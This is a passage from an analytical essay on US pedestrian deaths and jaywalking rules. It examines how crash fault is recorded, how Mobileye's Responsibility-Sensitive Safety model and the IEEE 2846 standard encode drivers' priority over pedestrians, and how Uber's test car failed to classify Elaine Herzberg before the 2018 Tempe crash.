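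California came closest to a wider review in 2021, when legislators passed a bill that would have replaced nearly all restrictions on crossing with a single rule against stepping out when doing so would create an immediate hazard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the California Senate analysis reprints, he condemned the unequal enforcement but argued that the bill might lead to more deaths, because 63% of the crashes that killed pedestrians resulted from pedestrians violating traffic controls or safety laws. The rule needs present-day evidence of this kind, but a pedestrian killed mid-block can be included in the 63% for failing to yield, and whether that is a violation depends on the rule Newsom was using the figure to defend.

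## Pedestrian deaths and how blame is recorded

Figures like Newsom's 63% come from crash reports, which police officers fill in after the pedestrian has died. What we can conclude from them depends on how officers assign fault, how many pedestrians die in the United States, and where they die.

### Deaths since 2009

In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died on American public roads, according to *Pedestrians* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA runs the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of crashes on public roads that kill somebody within 30 days. The states' own count for the same year is 7,237, but some states include deaths after 30 days, deaths in parking lots, and deaths of people on scooters or skateboards.

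*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths in 2025, 7% fewer than the year before. It is the latest full-year report from the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. The federal estimate, from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), is 6,529, a fall of 8%.

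Most of the improvement came in the first half of 2025. GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), the half-year edition from March, put deaths from January to June at 3,024, down 10.9%. If that count held up, deaths in the second half fell by only 3 or 4%. Over the full year, California accounted for 239 of the 505 fewer deaths, while North Carolina had 94 more than in 2024. The only estimate so far for 2026 covers all road users. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* (2026) put deaths from January to June at 16,750, down 2.5%.

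These falls follow a long rise. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, has compiled the federal counts back to 1975 in *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

| Year | Pedestrian deaths | Other road deaths | Pedestrians' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 (highest) | 8,096 | 42,997 | 16% |
| 2009 (lowest) | 4,109 | 29,774 | 12% |
| 2022 (recent peak) | 7,593 | 35,128 | 18% |
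| 2024 | 7,080 | 32,174 | 18% |

Between 2009 and 2024, pedestrian deaths rose by 72% and all other road deaths by 8%, so pedestrians made up a larger share of road deaths. *Dangerous by Design* (2026), by Smart Growth America, a group that campaigns for walkable streets, reports that pedestrian deaths also grew faster than the population and the miles people drove.

Children made up half of the pedestrians killed in cities in the 1920s, but only 172 of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in 2024 were 14 or younger. Since 1975 the pedestrian death rate for children under 13 has fallen by 92%. Some of that decline is probably because fewer children walk, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a reason for a recent fall in hit-and-run deaths among children.

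Pedestrian crashes seem to have become deadlier without becoming more common. Deaths rose by 16% between 2016 and 2024, while NHTSA's estimate of injured pedestrians fell by 17%, from 86,399 to 71,635. By these figures, of the pedestrians whom drivers killed or injured, 6.6% died in 2016 and 9% in 2024. Jackson and colleagues report a much larger rise, from 4% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2024, but their starting year predates the current federal injury survey, which began in 2016, and NHTSA warns that earlier estimates are not comparable.

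### Where and when pedestrians die

The breakdown for 2024 combines figures from NHTSA, IIHS, and Jackson and colleagues.

| | Largest group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Away from intersections, 73% | At intersections, 18%; shoulders, sidewalks, medians and similar, 9% |
| Light | Dark, 76% | Daylight, 20%; dawn or dusk, 4% |
| Road | Arterials, 63% | Smaller roads, 20%; interstates and freeways, 17% |
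| Speed limit | 45 mph or more, 50% | 35–40 mph, 28%; below 35 mph, 17%; unknown, 6% |
| Vehicle | SUVs, pickups and vans, 50% | Cars, 41%; large trucks, 8%; others, 2% |

Arterials are the main roads that carry through traffic across a city, often past shops, bus stops and driveways. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, a study by Naumann, West and colleagues from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, links the danger of these roads to the conflict between moving vehicles fast and giving people direct access to the shops alongside. *United States Fatal Pedestrian Crash Hot Spot Locations and Characteristics*, by Robert Schneider and colleagues (2021), identified 60 stretches of road where pedestrian deaths clustered between 2001 and 2016. On 70% of them, pedestrians had to cross at least five lanes.

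A vehicle with a tall, blunt front also raises a pedestrian's risk of dying by about 44% compared with one with a low, sloping front, according to IIHS research that Jackson and colleagues cite.

The 73% of deaths that happened away from intersections include people walking along roads with no sidewalk and people on freeways, as well as people crossing mid-block. Many of those killed on freeways are stranded motorists, road workers or tow-truck drivers, whom the police count as pedestrians because they are outside a vehicle. Excluding all 1,160 deaths on interstates and freeways leaves about 4,000 on ordinary roads away from intersections. Drivers' mid-block priority could have played a part only in the deaths of people who were crossing, and the published totals do not show how many were.

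The NHTSA, IIHS and GHSA summaries do not show how many pedestrians died in a crosswalk. FARS has a code for this, but the summaries divide deaths by whether they happened at an intersection. An intersection death can involve someone in a crosswalk who had the right of way, someone crossing against a signal, or someone cutting diagonally across the intersection. In 2024, 40% of pedestrian deaths among people aged 70 or over happened at intersections, compared with 23% among those aged 20 to 69.

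The risk is also unequal by race and income. Streetsblog USA (2026), citing the latest *Dangerous by Design*, reports 7.9 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 American Indians and Alaska Natives and 3.67 per 100,000 Black Americans, compared with 2.15 for the whole population. Black Americans, whom police in several cities ticket disproportionately for jaywalking, also die while walking at 1.7 times the national rate. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study* summarises a 2022 edition, in which the poorest neighbourhoods had 17% of the population and more than 30% of the deaths, at least twice the rate elsewhere. People may not have lived where they died, so this rate reflects the streets in poor neighbourhoods as much as the people walking on them. Three quarters of Schneider's 60 hot spots bordered low-income areas.

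### Other rich countries

In 2022 the United States had the highest pedestrian death rate of the 28 rich countries that Naumann and colleagues compared, at 2.33 deaths per 100,000 people. That was about three times the median of 0.73 for the other 27. In 2013, the first year of the comparison, South Korea, Lithuania and Poland all had higher rates than the United States.

| Pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people | 2013 | 2022 |
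|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.55 | 2.33 |
| South Korea | 3.93 | 1.81 |
| Poland | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| Japan | 1.47 | 0.93 |
| United Kingdom | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Germany | 0.69 | 0.44 |

A newer comparison by Smart Growth America found that from 2014 to 2024, pedestrian deaths fell by 30% in Japan, 20% in Germany and 10% in the United Kingdom, but rose by 45% in the United States.

Britain lets people cross almost anywhere, and its pedestrian death rate is about a quarter of America's. This weakens the case that jaywalking laws keep pedestrians alive, but it doesn't show that repealing them would save lives, because British cars, roads and speeds differ too.

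Priority can't explain the American rise either, since drivers had priority mid-block in 2009 and still had it in 2024, while deaths went up by 72%. Naumann and colleagues point instead to larger vehicles, fast multilane roads and growing poverty in suburbs where people have few safe places to walk. But the same rule can become deadlier if it leaves pedestrians to keep out of the way, because their mistakes kill more of them as vehicles get heavier and roads get faster.

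### How a crash record is made

An officer who attends a fatal crash fills in the state's crash form. Most forms follow a voluntary federal template, with a diagram, a short narrative, and codes for where everyone was and what each person did to contribute to the crash. The codes for pedestrians typically include failure to yield the right of way, darting into the road, being in the road improperly and not being visible, for instance because of dark clothing. Analysts in each state then enter the case in FARS, the federal database of fatal crashes, using the police report and records from medical examiners, ambulance services, and vehicle and licence files. FARS also has a code for improper crossing.

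California's form also requires a single "primary collision factor". If a speeding driver kills someone crossing mid-block, the officer can list both violations but must choose one as primary. Anyone who tabulates primary factors will then attribute the death entirely to either the driver or the pedestrian.

After a fatal crash, the officer can usually interview the driver but not the pedestrian. A driver who says "she came out of nowhere" has an interest in saying so and may also believe it, particularly at night. The officer may be able to check the driver's account against other witnesses or video, but on a dark arterial road at 10 p.m. there may be neither. In almost a quarter of pedestrian deaths the driver fled, so the officer may have no account at all.

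Physical evidence is also easier to collect from the pedestrian than from the driver. A medical examiner can test a dead pedestrian's blood for alcohol, whereas a driver who fled may be sober by the time police find him. NHTSA fills such gaps with statistical estimates, which indicate that 27% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024 involved a pedestrian over the usual legal alcohol limit for drivers, and 15% involved a driver over it. Distraction is harder to establish. A driver can put a phone away before anyone arrives, while earbuds stay on a pedestrian's body. Pedestrians are now recorded as distracted more often than drivers, but Jackson and colleagues think the true rates are higher for both, especially for drivers, because other people may not see what they are doing.

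Police records may also understate speeding. Officers linked only 8.1% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 to a driver exceeding the speed limit, while NHTSA classed 29% of all road deaths that year as related to speeding. Part of the gap exists because NHTSA also counts driving too fast for the conditions. But without skid marks, video or data from the car, an officer often has little evidence of its speed besides the driver's word.

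Two studies show how far judgements of fault can diverge. In *Analyzing Fault in Pedestrian–Motor Vehicle Crashes in North Carolina* (2010), Gudmundur Ulfarsson and colleagues used police reports from 1997 to 2000 and found pedestrians at fault in 59% of the crashes, drivers in 32% and both in 9%. In *Killed by Automobile* (1999), Charles Komanoff and the New York campaign group Right of Way reviewed police records of pedestrian deaths in the city from 1994 to 1997. They held the driver largely or wholly culpable in about three quarters of the cases with enough detail to judge.

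The two results can both be true. New York has far more crosswalks than North Carolina, and more drivers turning across them. The New York reviewers were also campaigners who applied their own standard of culpability, and the cases they left out for lack of detail may have differed from the rest. To find out how often officers get fault wrong, researchers would need to reconstruct a random sample of crashes from video or vehicle data and compare the results with the forms.

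### Deaths per crossing

Even if three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections, crossing there may not be more dangerous. The risk also depends on how many people cross in each place, and hardly anyone counts them. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States has data on miles driven but no good national data on miles walked. Naumann and colleagues had to divide deaths by population for a similar reason.

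In a hypothetical city, drivers injure 75 pedestrians a year crossing mid-block and 25 at crosswalks. The table shows the risk under two assumptions about how the residents' 10 million crossings are split between mid-block and crosswalks.

| | Mid-block | Crosswalks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 75 | 25 |
| Crossings, if crosswalks are rare | 8 million | 2 million |
| Injuries per million crossings | 9.4 | 12.5 |
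| Crossings, if crosswalks are common | 2 million | 8 million |
| Injuries per million crossings | 37.5 | 3.1 |

The same 100 injuries could mean that crossing mid-block is a quarter safer than crossing at a crosswalk or twelve times as dangerous, depending on the share of crossings made mid-block. Mid-block crossing is riskier per crossing whenever its share of injuries exceeds its share of crossings. In this city, it is safer only if people make more than 75% of their crossings mid-block. That might be true of a suburban arterial with half a mile between signals, but it is unlikely in a downtown with a crosswalk at every corner.

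Even an accurate count of crossings would not show how much risk comes from the choice of crossing point, because the places differ in other ways. Someone crossing mid-block is more likely to be on a wide, fast road after dark, so in a raw comparison the danger of the road would look like the danger of crossing mid-block. The comparison also depends on whether we count crashes or deaths. Jackson and colleagues report that in recent years turning vehicles were involved in slightly more pedestrian crashes than vehicles going straight, but only 1.1% of the turning crashes were fatal, compared with 11.9% of the crashes involving vehicles going straight.

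Studies that count crossings do not all support the same side. In *Illegal Pedestrian Crossing at Signalised Intersections*, Mark King and colleagues (2009) compared observations of pedestrians at signalised junctions in central Brisbane, Australia, with police crash data for the same sites. People who crossed against the lights, or near the lights without using them, had about eight times the crash risk per crossing of those who crossed legally. Rule-breakers may be more likely to be hurried or drunk, but an eightfold difference is too large to dismiss.

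Painted crosswalks without a signal offer much less protection. In *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations*, Charles Zegeer and colleagues (2005) compared 1,000 marked crosswalks with 1,000 unmarked ones in 30 American cities. None had a signal or stop sign to halt traffic. The researchers estimated pedestrian numbers at each site so they could compare crash rates rather than crash counts. On two-lane roads, the markings made no significant difference to the crash rate. On multilane roads with more than about 12,000 vehicles a day, the rate was higher at marked crosswalks with no other safety features than at unmarked ones.

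The law gave pedestrians priority at both kinds of crosswalk in Zegeer's study. At the Brisbane signals, traffic had also actually stopped. Mid-block crossing is therefore dangerous partly because drivers there don't expect to stop and the law doesn't make them yield. We can't use its risk per crossing under today's rule to predict the risk if cars reliably slowed for people at the kerb.

### Who could have prevented the crash

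Even when a fault code is correct, people usually read more into it than it records. In the earlier example of the woman who steps out mid-block, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour hits her, and the officer codes her as failing to yield. If the car had been travelling at 25, it would have stopped in time and there would have been no crash to report, even though she did the same thing. On a street with a 30 mph limit, the driver would have been within the law at either speed. The code correctly identifies who had to yield but leaves out the effect of the car's speed.

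Sometimes the driver could not have stopped, as when a person steps out from behind a parked van two metres in front of a moving car. No right-of-way rule would prevent these deaths unless cars crept past every parked vehicle. The code "failure to yield" does not distinguish them from deaths that a modest drop in speed would have prevented.

Newsom's 63% figure is circular as a defence of drivers' priority. It is also weak evidence for keeping the crossing offence, because those pedestrians died while the offence was in force. The figure is at least as good evidence that the threat of a fine didn't stop them from crossing. To support his prediction of more deaths, Newsom needed to show that more people would cross, or would cross more carelessly, without that threat.

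To judge whether a death was preventable, investigators need to know the car's speed, when the pedestrian came into view, and how far away they were at that moment. A police officer who arrives afterwards can often only estimate these. Automated cars record all three as they drive, so investigators can work out whether the car would have stopped in time if it had slowed for the pedestrian at the kerb.

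## Right of way in a formal safety model

Whether an automated car slows for a pedestrian at the kerb depends on its specification, and most makers keep theirs private. The clearest exception is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and automated systems to car makers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the model with proofs, and its revised version has a section on pedestrians. We can check the second premise, that software takes over the old rules, against that section.

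### Due care as a distance

Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, requires people to take "reasonable care", which is too vague an instruction for a machine. The three authors wanted a precise version that would agree with how people already interpret the law, let a car drive briskly enough not to block traffic, and let engineers prove that a car obeys it.

They wanted proof because road testing would take too long. They estimated that human driving kills somebody about once in a million hours, and that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the planner. Waymo's report of September 2026 covered less than a hundredth of that distance.

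The other two aims matter more for right of way. A model that has to match how people already read the law will inherit drivers' priority by design. The aim of keeping traffic moving counts against any rule that makes cars slow down for everyone at the kerb.

RSS has five rules, which the authors present as common sense:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
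3. "Right-of-way is given, not taken."
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first rule produces the formula on which the others build. When one car follows another, the smallest safe gap between them is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The rear car's response time is ρ (rho), and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car must allow for. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

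If both cars are travelling at 30 miles per hour, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 22 metres. The rear car may still hit the front car at that distance if the front car brakes harder than B. An infinite B would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, which determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

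When the gap is too small, the situation is "dangerous" and each car must make a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *B*. If they collide, whichever car failed to make the proper response is responsible. A proof by induction shows that if every car responds properly, no cars collide.

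### Who yields to pedestrians

The model also needs a rule for who goes first where two paths cross. For pedestrians, section 3.8 of the paper bases this on the type of road and any traffic signal. On a typical residential street, vehicles must yield to pedestrians. Cars have priority on other roads with a sidewalk where, by common sense, drivers need not worry that someone on it will suddenly run into the road. At a crossing with signals, priority depends on the light.

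In one of the paper's examples, a car with priority approaches a green light while a pedestrian waits at a red one. The planner is allowed to assume that she will stay on the sidewalk, so the car can keep to its normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If she steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits her, the car is "not responsible".

RSS gives pedestrians more priority on residential streets than the American model code, which makes anyone crossing mid-block yield on every kind of road. RSS also contains no crossing offence. But on a main road with a sidewalk, a driver has much the same priority under RSS as under the code, and most American pedestrian deaths happen on arterials. The RSS paper justifies this priority by common sense and cites no statute. Motordom spent the 1920s trying to make that view of the street common sense.

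RSS also changes how priority relates to due care. In the model code, due care overrides priority, so a court can ask whether a careful driver who saw the woman at the kerb would have slowed down. In RSS, the planner uses priority as one input in working out what care requires. Where the car has priority, care requires no response to her until she moves, so the car may pass her at full speed. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study that restates RSS in a formal logic of duties, describes the model as combining an obligation to avoid aggressive driving with a permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving is "fundamentally social", since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

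Two duties limit the permission. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake and let her pass. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a white paper that applies RSS to common types of crash, describes the same duty for two cars. It acknowledges that RSS may then put all the blame on the driver who had priority, even though most people would blame both drivers.

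The other duty, rule 5, requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who breaks the rules if it can do so by braking harder or swerving, without hitting anybody else. The formal definition covers only manoeuvres that prevent the collision. When a crash is unavoidable, this rule does not require the car to slow down before hitting the person, though any sensible maker would have it brake anyway.

The proof that nobody collides also assumes that pedestrians make the proper response, which on a main road means staying on the sidewalk until there is a gap in traffic. A car can therefore kill someone who steps out too close to it without contradicting the proof. Mobileye says in *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) that it believes a car following the five rules "will never cause an accident". Like the "failure to yield" code on a police form, this claim doesn't address whether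 a slower car would have stopped in time.

### The woman at the kerb

Take again the woman who steps out mid-block, 15 metres ahead of the car. Assume that the car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, then brakes at 4 m/s², and must stop half a metre short of her. If its specification requires it to be ready for her before she moves, its whole stopping distance has to fit into 14.5 metres. She is not moving along the road, so the last term of the formula drops out:

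vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b ≤ 14.5 metres

The highest speed that satisfies this is 8 metres per second, or about 18 miles per hour.

If the car has priority, it may be travelling at 30 miles per hour. Even if it does not accelerate, it covers 6.7 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 8.3 metres for braking, and the car hits her at about 24 miles per hour. The table also shows the results for brakes twice as strong.

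| | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Car must be ready to stop for her: highest speed allowed | 18 mph | 24 mph |
| Car has priority and does 30 mph: speed at which it hits her | 24 mph | 15 mph |

Even with the stronger brakes, stopping from 30 miles per hour takes about 18 metres. Rule 5 can therefore help her only if the car has somewhere safe to swerve.

The assumed braking strength also affects who is to blame. For a car with priority at 30 miles per hour, the safe distance is about 33 metres with the weaker braking and 20 metres with the stronger. If a pedestrian steps out closer than that, the car is not responsible under the basic rules. A maker that assumed weak brakes would therefore enlarge the zone in which the pedestrian is at fault. Rule 5 reduces this advantage by requiring the car to brake harder than b if that would avoid hitting her.

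Being ready for her also delays the car more than the table suggests, because the allowed speed keeps falling as the car gets closer. With the weaker braking, it would be about 8 miles per hour at 5 metres. On a shopping street with people standing all along the kerb, traffic would crawl. The RSS paper rejects such driving as overly defensive.

Giving the woman priority in RSS would not produce the 18 mph limit unless a regulator also changed the assumption about how far a standing person might move. In the paper's example of a pedestrian standing on a residential street, RSS assumes that she accelerates at 2 m/s² for up to half a second and then brakes at the same rate, covering at most 50 centimetres. The car must therefore be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around her. Read literally, this condition lets a car pass her at any speed with a metre to spare, even though she has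 priority. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that vehicles on such streets must yield and be cautious.

### Pedestrians the sensors cannot see

The fourth rule covers people hidden behind parked vans and other obstacles, and it has changed substantially. In an early version of the paper, which Mobileye followed in its white paper, a car that hits a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle on a residential road is not responsible if it meets two conditions. First, it must not have accelerated during its response time, counted from the moment she became visible, and must then have braked. Second, its average speed from that moment until the collision must have been lower than hers.

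To be certain of meeting this demanding standard, a car has to be able to stop in a distance no longer than the sideways gap between itself and the hiding place. If it passes a row of parked cars with 2 metres to spare, responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², the paper's formula limits it to about 5.5 miles per hour. Doubling the braking strength raises the limit to about 6.5. Both speeds are close to the limit of about 5 miles per hour that Brad Templeton rejected.

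The later version replaces the speed comparison with limits on what a planner has to expect. The planner must allow for a hidden road user at every spot the sensors cannot see, moving at any speed considered reasonable for that place. For a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that "the car can assume that the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in", meaning that the child will not dart out in front of the car. Once the child is visible, the car must respond as it would to anybody else.

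How cautious the newer rule makes a car depends almost entirely on where somebody sets those bounds. Assuming a low top speed for a hidden child lets cars pass parked vehicles quickly, while assuming a high one could make them crawl again. Mobileye now illustrates the rule with a crowded school drop-off zone, where it expects extra caution because children act unpredictably, but a child can also run out from between parked cars on an ordinary street.

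### What counts as foreseeable

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addressed the same problem in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, which Mobileye lists among the standards work related to RSS. Developers who follow the standard must consider a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. In overview slides from just before publication, IEEE (2022) defined this as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

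The definition concerns how often people do something, regardless of whether it is allowed. Crossing against the signal can be foreseeable, and the working group included that case in the standard. IEEE 2846 therefore allows for a wider range of pedestrian behavior than the paper's red-light example, which assumes that the person waiting will obey the signal.

The standard's choice of scenarios still reflects where people are legally supposed to cross. Only one of the seven initial driving situations in the slides is specifically about people crossing the road, and it covers those in or near a crosswalk. Someone walking along a mid-block sidewalk falls under a different situation, driving next to another road user who keeps to a separate path. There, developers must assume upper limits on how fast the person can move and accelerate sideways, and on their response time. The slides give no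 values for these limits.

The values can determine whether the car slows down. Suppose the woman is standing 2 metres to the side of the car's path. A car doing 30 miles per hour covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds. If the planner's assumed maximum speed for her is 1.5 metres per second, the average for one unsignalled crosswalk in the working group's survey of research, she covers 1.7 metres and does not reach the car's path in time, so the planner detects no conflict. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 2.8 metres per second, a fast walk, on the principle that a slight overestimate is safer. At that speed she covers 3.1 metres and is in front of the car, so the planner has a reason to slow down.

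Another rule in the September 2026 method applies regardless of priority. It classes any pedestrian already on the road ahead as critical if they are within twice the car's braking distance. At 30 miles per hour and a deceleration of 4 m/s², that is 45 metres, compared with 33 metres under the RSS formula.

Two rows in the survey of research on walking speeds are labelled "jaywalker". One includes a top speed of 12.4 metres per second, about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car that allowed for pedestrians that fast could hardly move in a city, so developers have to assume a lower speed. IEEE (2024) published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, on choosing and validating the values. The working group warns that following it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

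A May 2026 amendment to IEEE 2846 covers more scenarios and road users. The status report by IEEE (2026) from that month lists eight active voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye. No city or pedestrian organisation is on the list, though government agencies such as the US Department of Transportation sometimes attend as observers.

### Tests with real encounters

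Mobileye published RSS without testing its pedestrian rules on real encounters. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, using data from Shanghai. They extracted nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians from 8,000 recorded trips by human drivers, and sorted the conflicts into 16 basic scenarios. Crossing conflicts were the most frequent and the most serious. The researchers rebuilt these conflicts in simulation and replaced each human-driven car with a virtual automated one controlled by RSS.

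They then searched for parameter values that would maximize the car's safety and minimize overcaution. With the values they chose, RSS was safer than both the human drivers and automatic emergency braking, a feature of many ordinary cars that brakes when a crash is imminent. It also gave the smoothest driving.

This is good evidence that RSS can handle pedestrians better than people do, at least in simulation. It does not isolate the effect of priority, because Wang and colleagues did not make the comparison needed for the third premise, between RSS under drivers' priority and RSS under pedestrian priority. Their search method also produces a set of compromises in which greater safety requires more caution, and somebody has to choose one. The recorded trips show how people in Shanghai cross when they expect drivers to behave as they usually do there. They might cross differently in front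 of cars that reliably stopped.

Researchers have since adapted the model. *Automatic Driving Passage Strategies for Signal-Free Pedestrian Crosswalks* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for crosswalks without signals and tests it in a traffic simulator. *SafeCast* (2025) adds RSS to a system that forecasts how road users will move. It infers limits on acceleration and braking from their past movements, partly to make the model less cautious. That makes the assumptions more realistic, but also ties them to habits people formed under the existing rules.

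Another criticism, made in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), is that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a vehicle departs from the proper response in a way that helps other road users. The paper instead measures responsibility by how much one road user's movements reduce another's options. By that measure, a car that approaches a kerb at 30 miles per hour might bear some responsibility for leaving the woman so little room for error.

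### A setting a city could change

The RSS formula works whether cars or pedestrians have priority on main roads. Intel's open-source RSS library relies on other software to classify each encounter between two road users before it checks whether the distance between them is safe. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* explains that the library would otherwise impose a particular form of map data and priority rules on everyone who used it. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* also describes the numerical assumptions as "open for discussion/regulation" and leaves users free to change them, even after release.

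So priority is an input to RSS. A city that wanted pedestrians to go first on its main streets could, in principle, ask makers to treat those streets as residential. Engineers would have to retest the cars and revise the assumption about how far a standing person may move, but they would not have to redesign the model. Mobileye encourages local adjustment, which it compares to setting speed limits. Its example is a country that requires a greater distance between vehicles. It does not discuss changing pedestrians' priority.

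This weakens one version of the fourth premise, that building rules into machines makes the rules hard to change. But a city needs to know that a setting exists, have the legal authority to require a change, and have a way to check that the cars comply. A resident can read a speed limit on a sign, but can't see from the sidewalk which streets a car's software classes as residential, or what running speed it uses for a child.

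Mobileye is the main company known to use RSS in automated cars. In 2023 it described the model as the basis of its cars' driving policy, the part of the software that chooses manoeuvres. According to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*, Volkswagen's driverless ID. Buzz van, which Uber planned to use in Los Angeles from 2026, also uses that policy. In 2019 a Chinese industry alliance approved a standard that takes its definitions of minimum safe distance and proper response from RSS.

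*ScenePilot* (2026), a study on generating difficult test scenarios, calls RSS "widely adopted", which is true among researchers. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that run some of their driving functions on remote computers. But Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, describes its software as a learned model with a separate layer that checks its planned paths. RSS therefore shows how one company wrote drivers' priority into a specification, but reveals little about the driverless cars that most Americans have encountered so far.

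That may change if Mobileye's plans succeed. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that the company intends to start its own American robotaxi service with about 100 cars in 2027 and expand to roughly 17,000 within five years. Cities where it operates could then ask the company which of their streets it treats as residential.

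## Right of way in prediction, rule rankings and training data

RSS states its priority rule in a published paper, where anyone can read and dispute it. In other driving software the rule is harder to find. It may be in the forecasts of what pedestrians will do, the ranking of the car's aims, the score for entering an intersection, or the recorded drives from which the software learns. If the software forecasts that nobody will cross mid-block, the car has as little reason to slow for the woman at the kerb as a car programmed to take priority.

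### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour. She died at the scene. The ride-hailing company Uber was testing its driving software in the Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. It is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. The road was dry, most of the street lights were working, and the speed limit was 45 miles per hour. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) to the north, and the nearest one to the south was half a mile away. The median beside the crash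 site had signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but it also had bricks laid in an X that looked like a footpath.

Uber's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For instance, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and predicted they would stay still.

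The software assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian elsewhere would cross by projecting the person's movement forward, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again.

Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, and it was never "pedestrian".

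| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stays still |
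| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car slowed slightly at the end because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection, not because of her.

When the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, there was no longer room to do so and a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second in such an emergency, without alerting the operator. The company was worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and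 began planning a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off in automated mode because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television program for the whole trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the program was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", but the car's sensors had been tracking Herzberg for more than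 five seconds.

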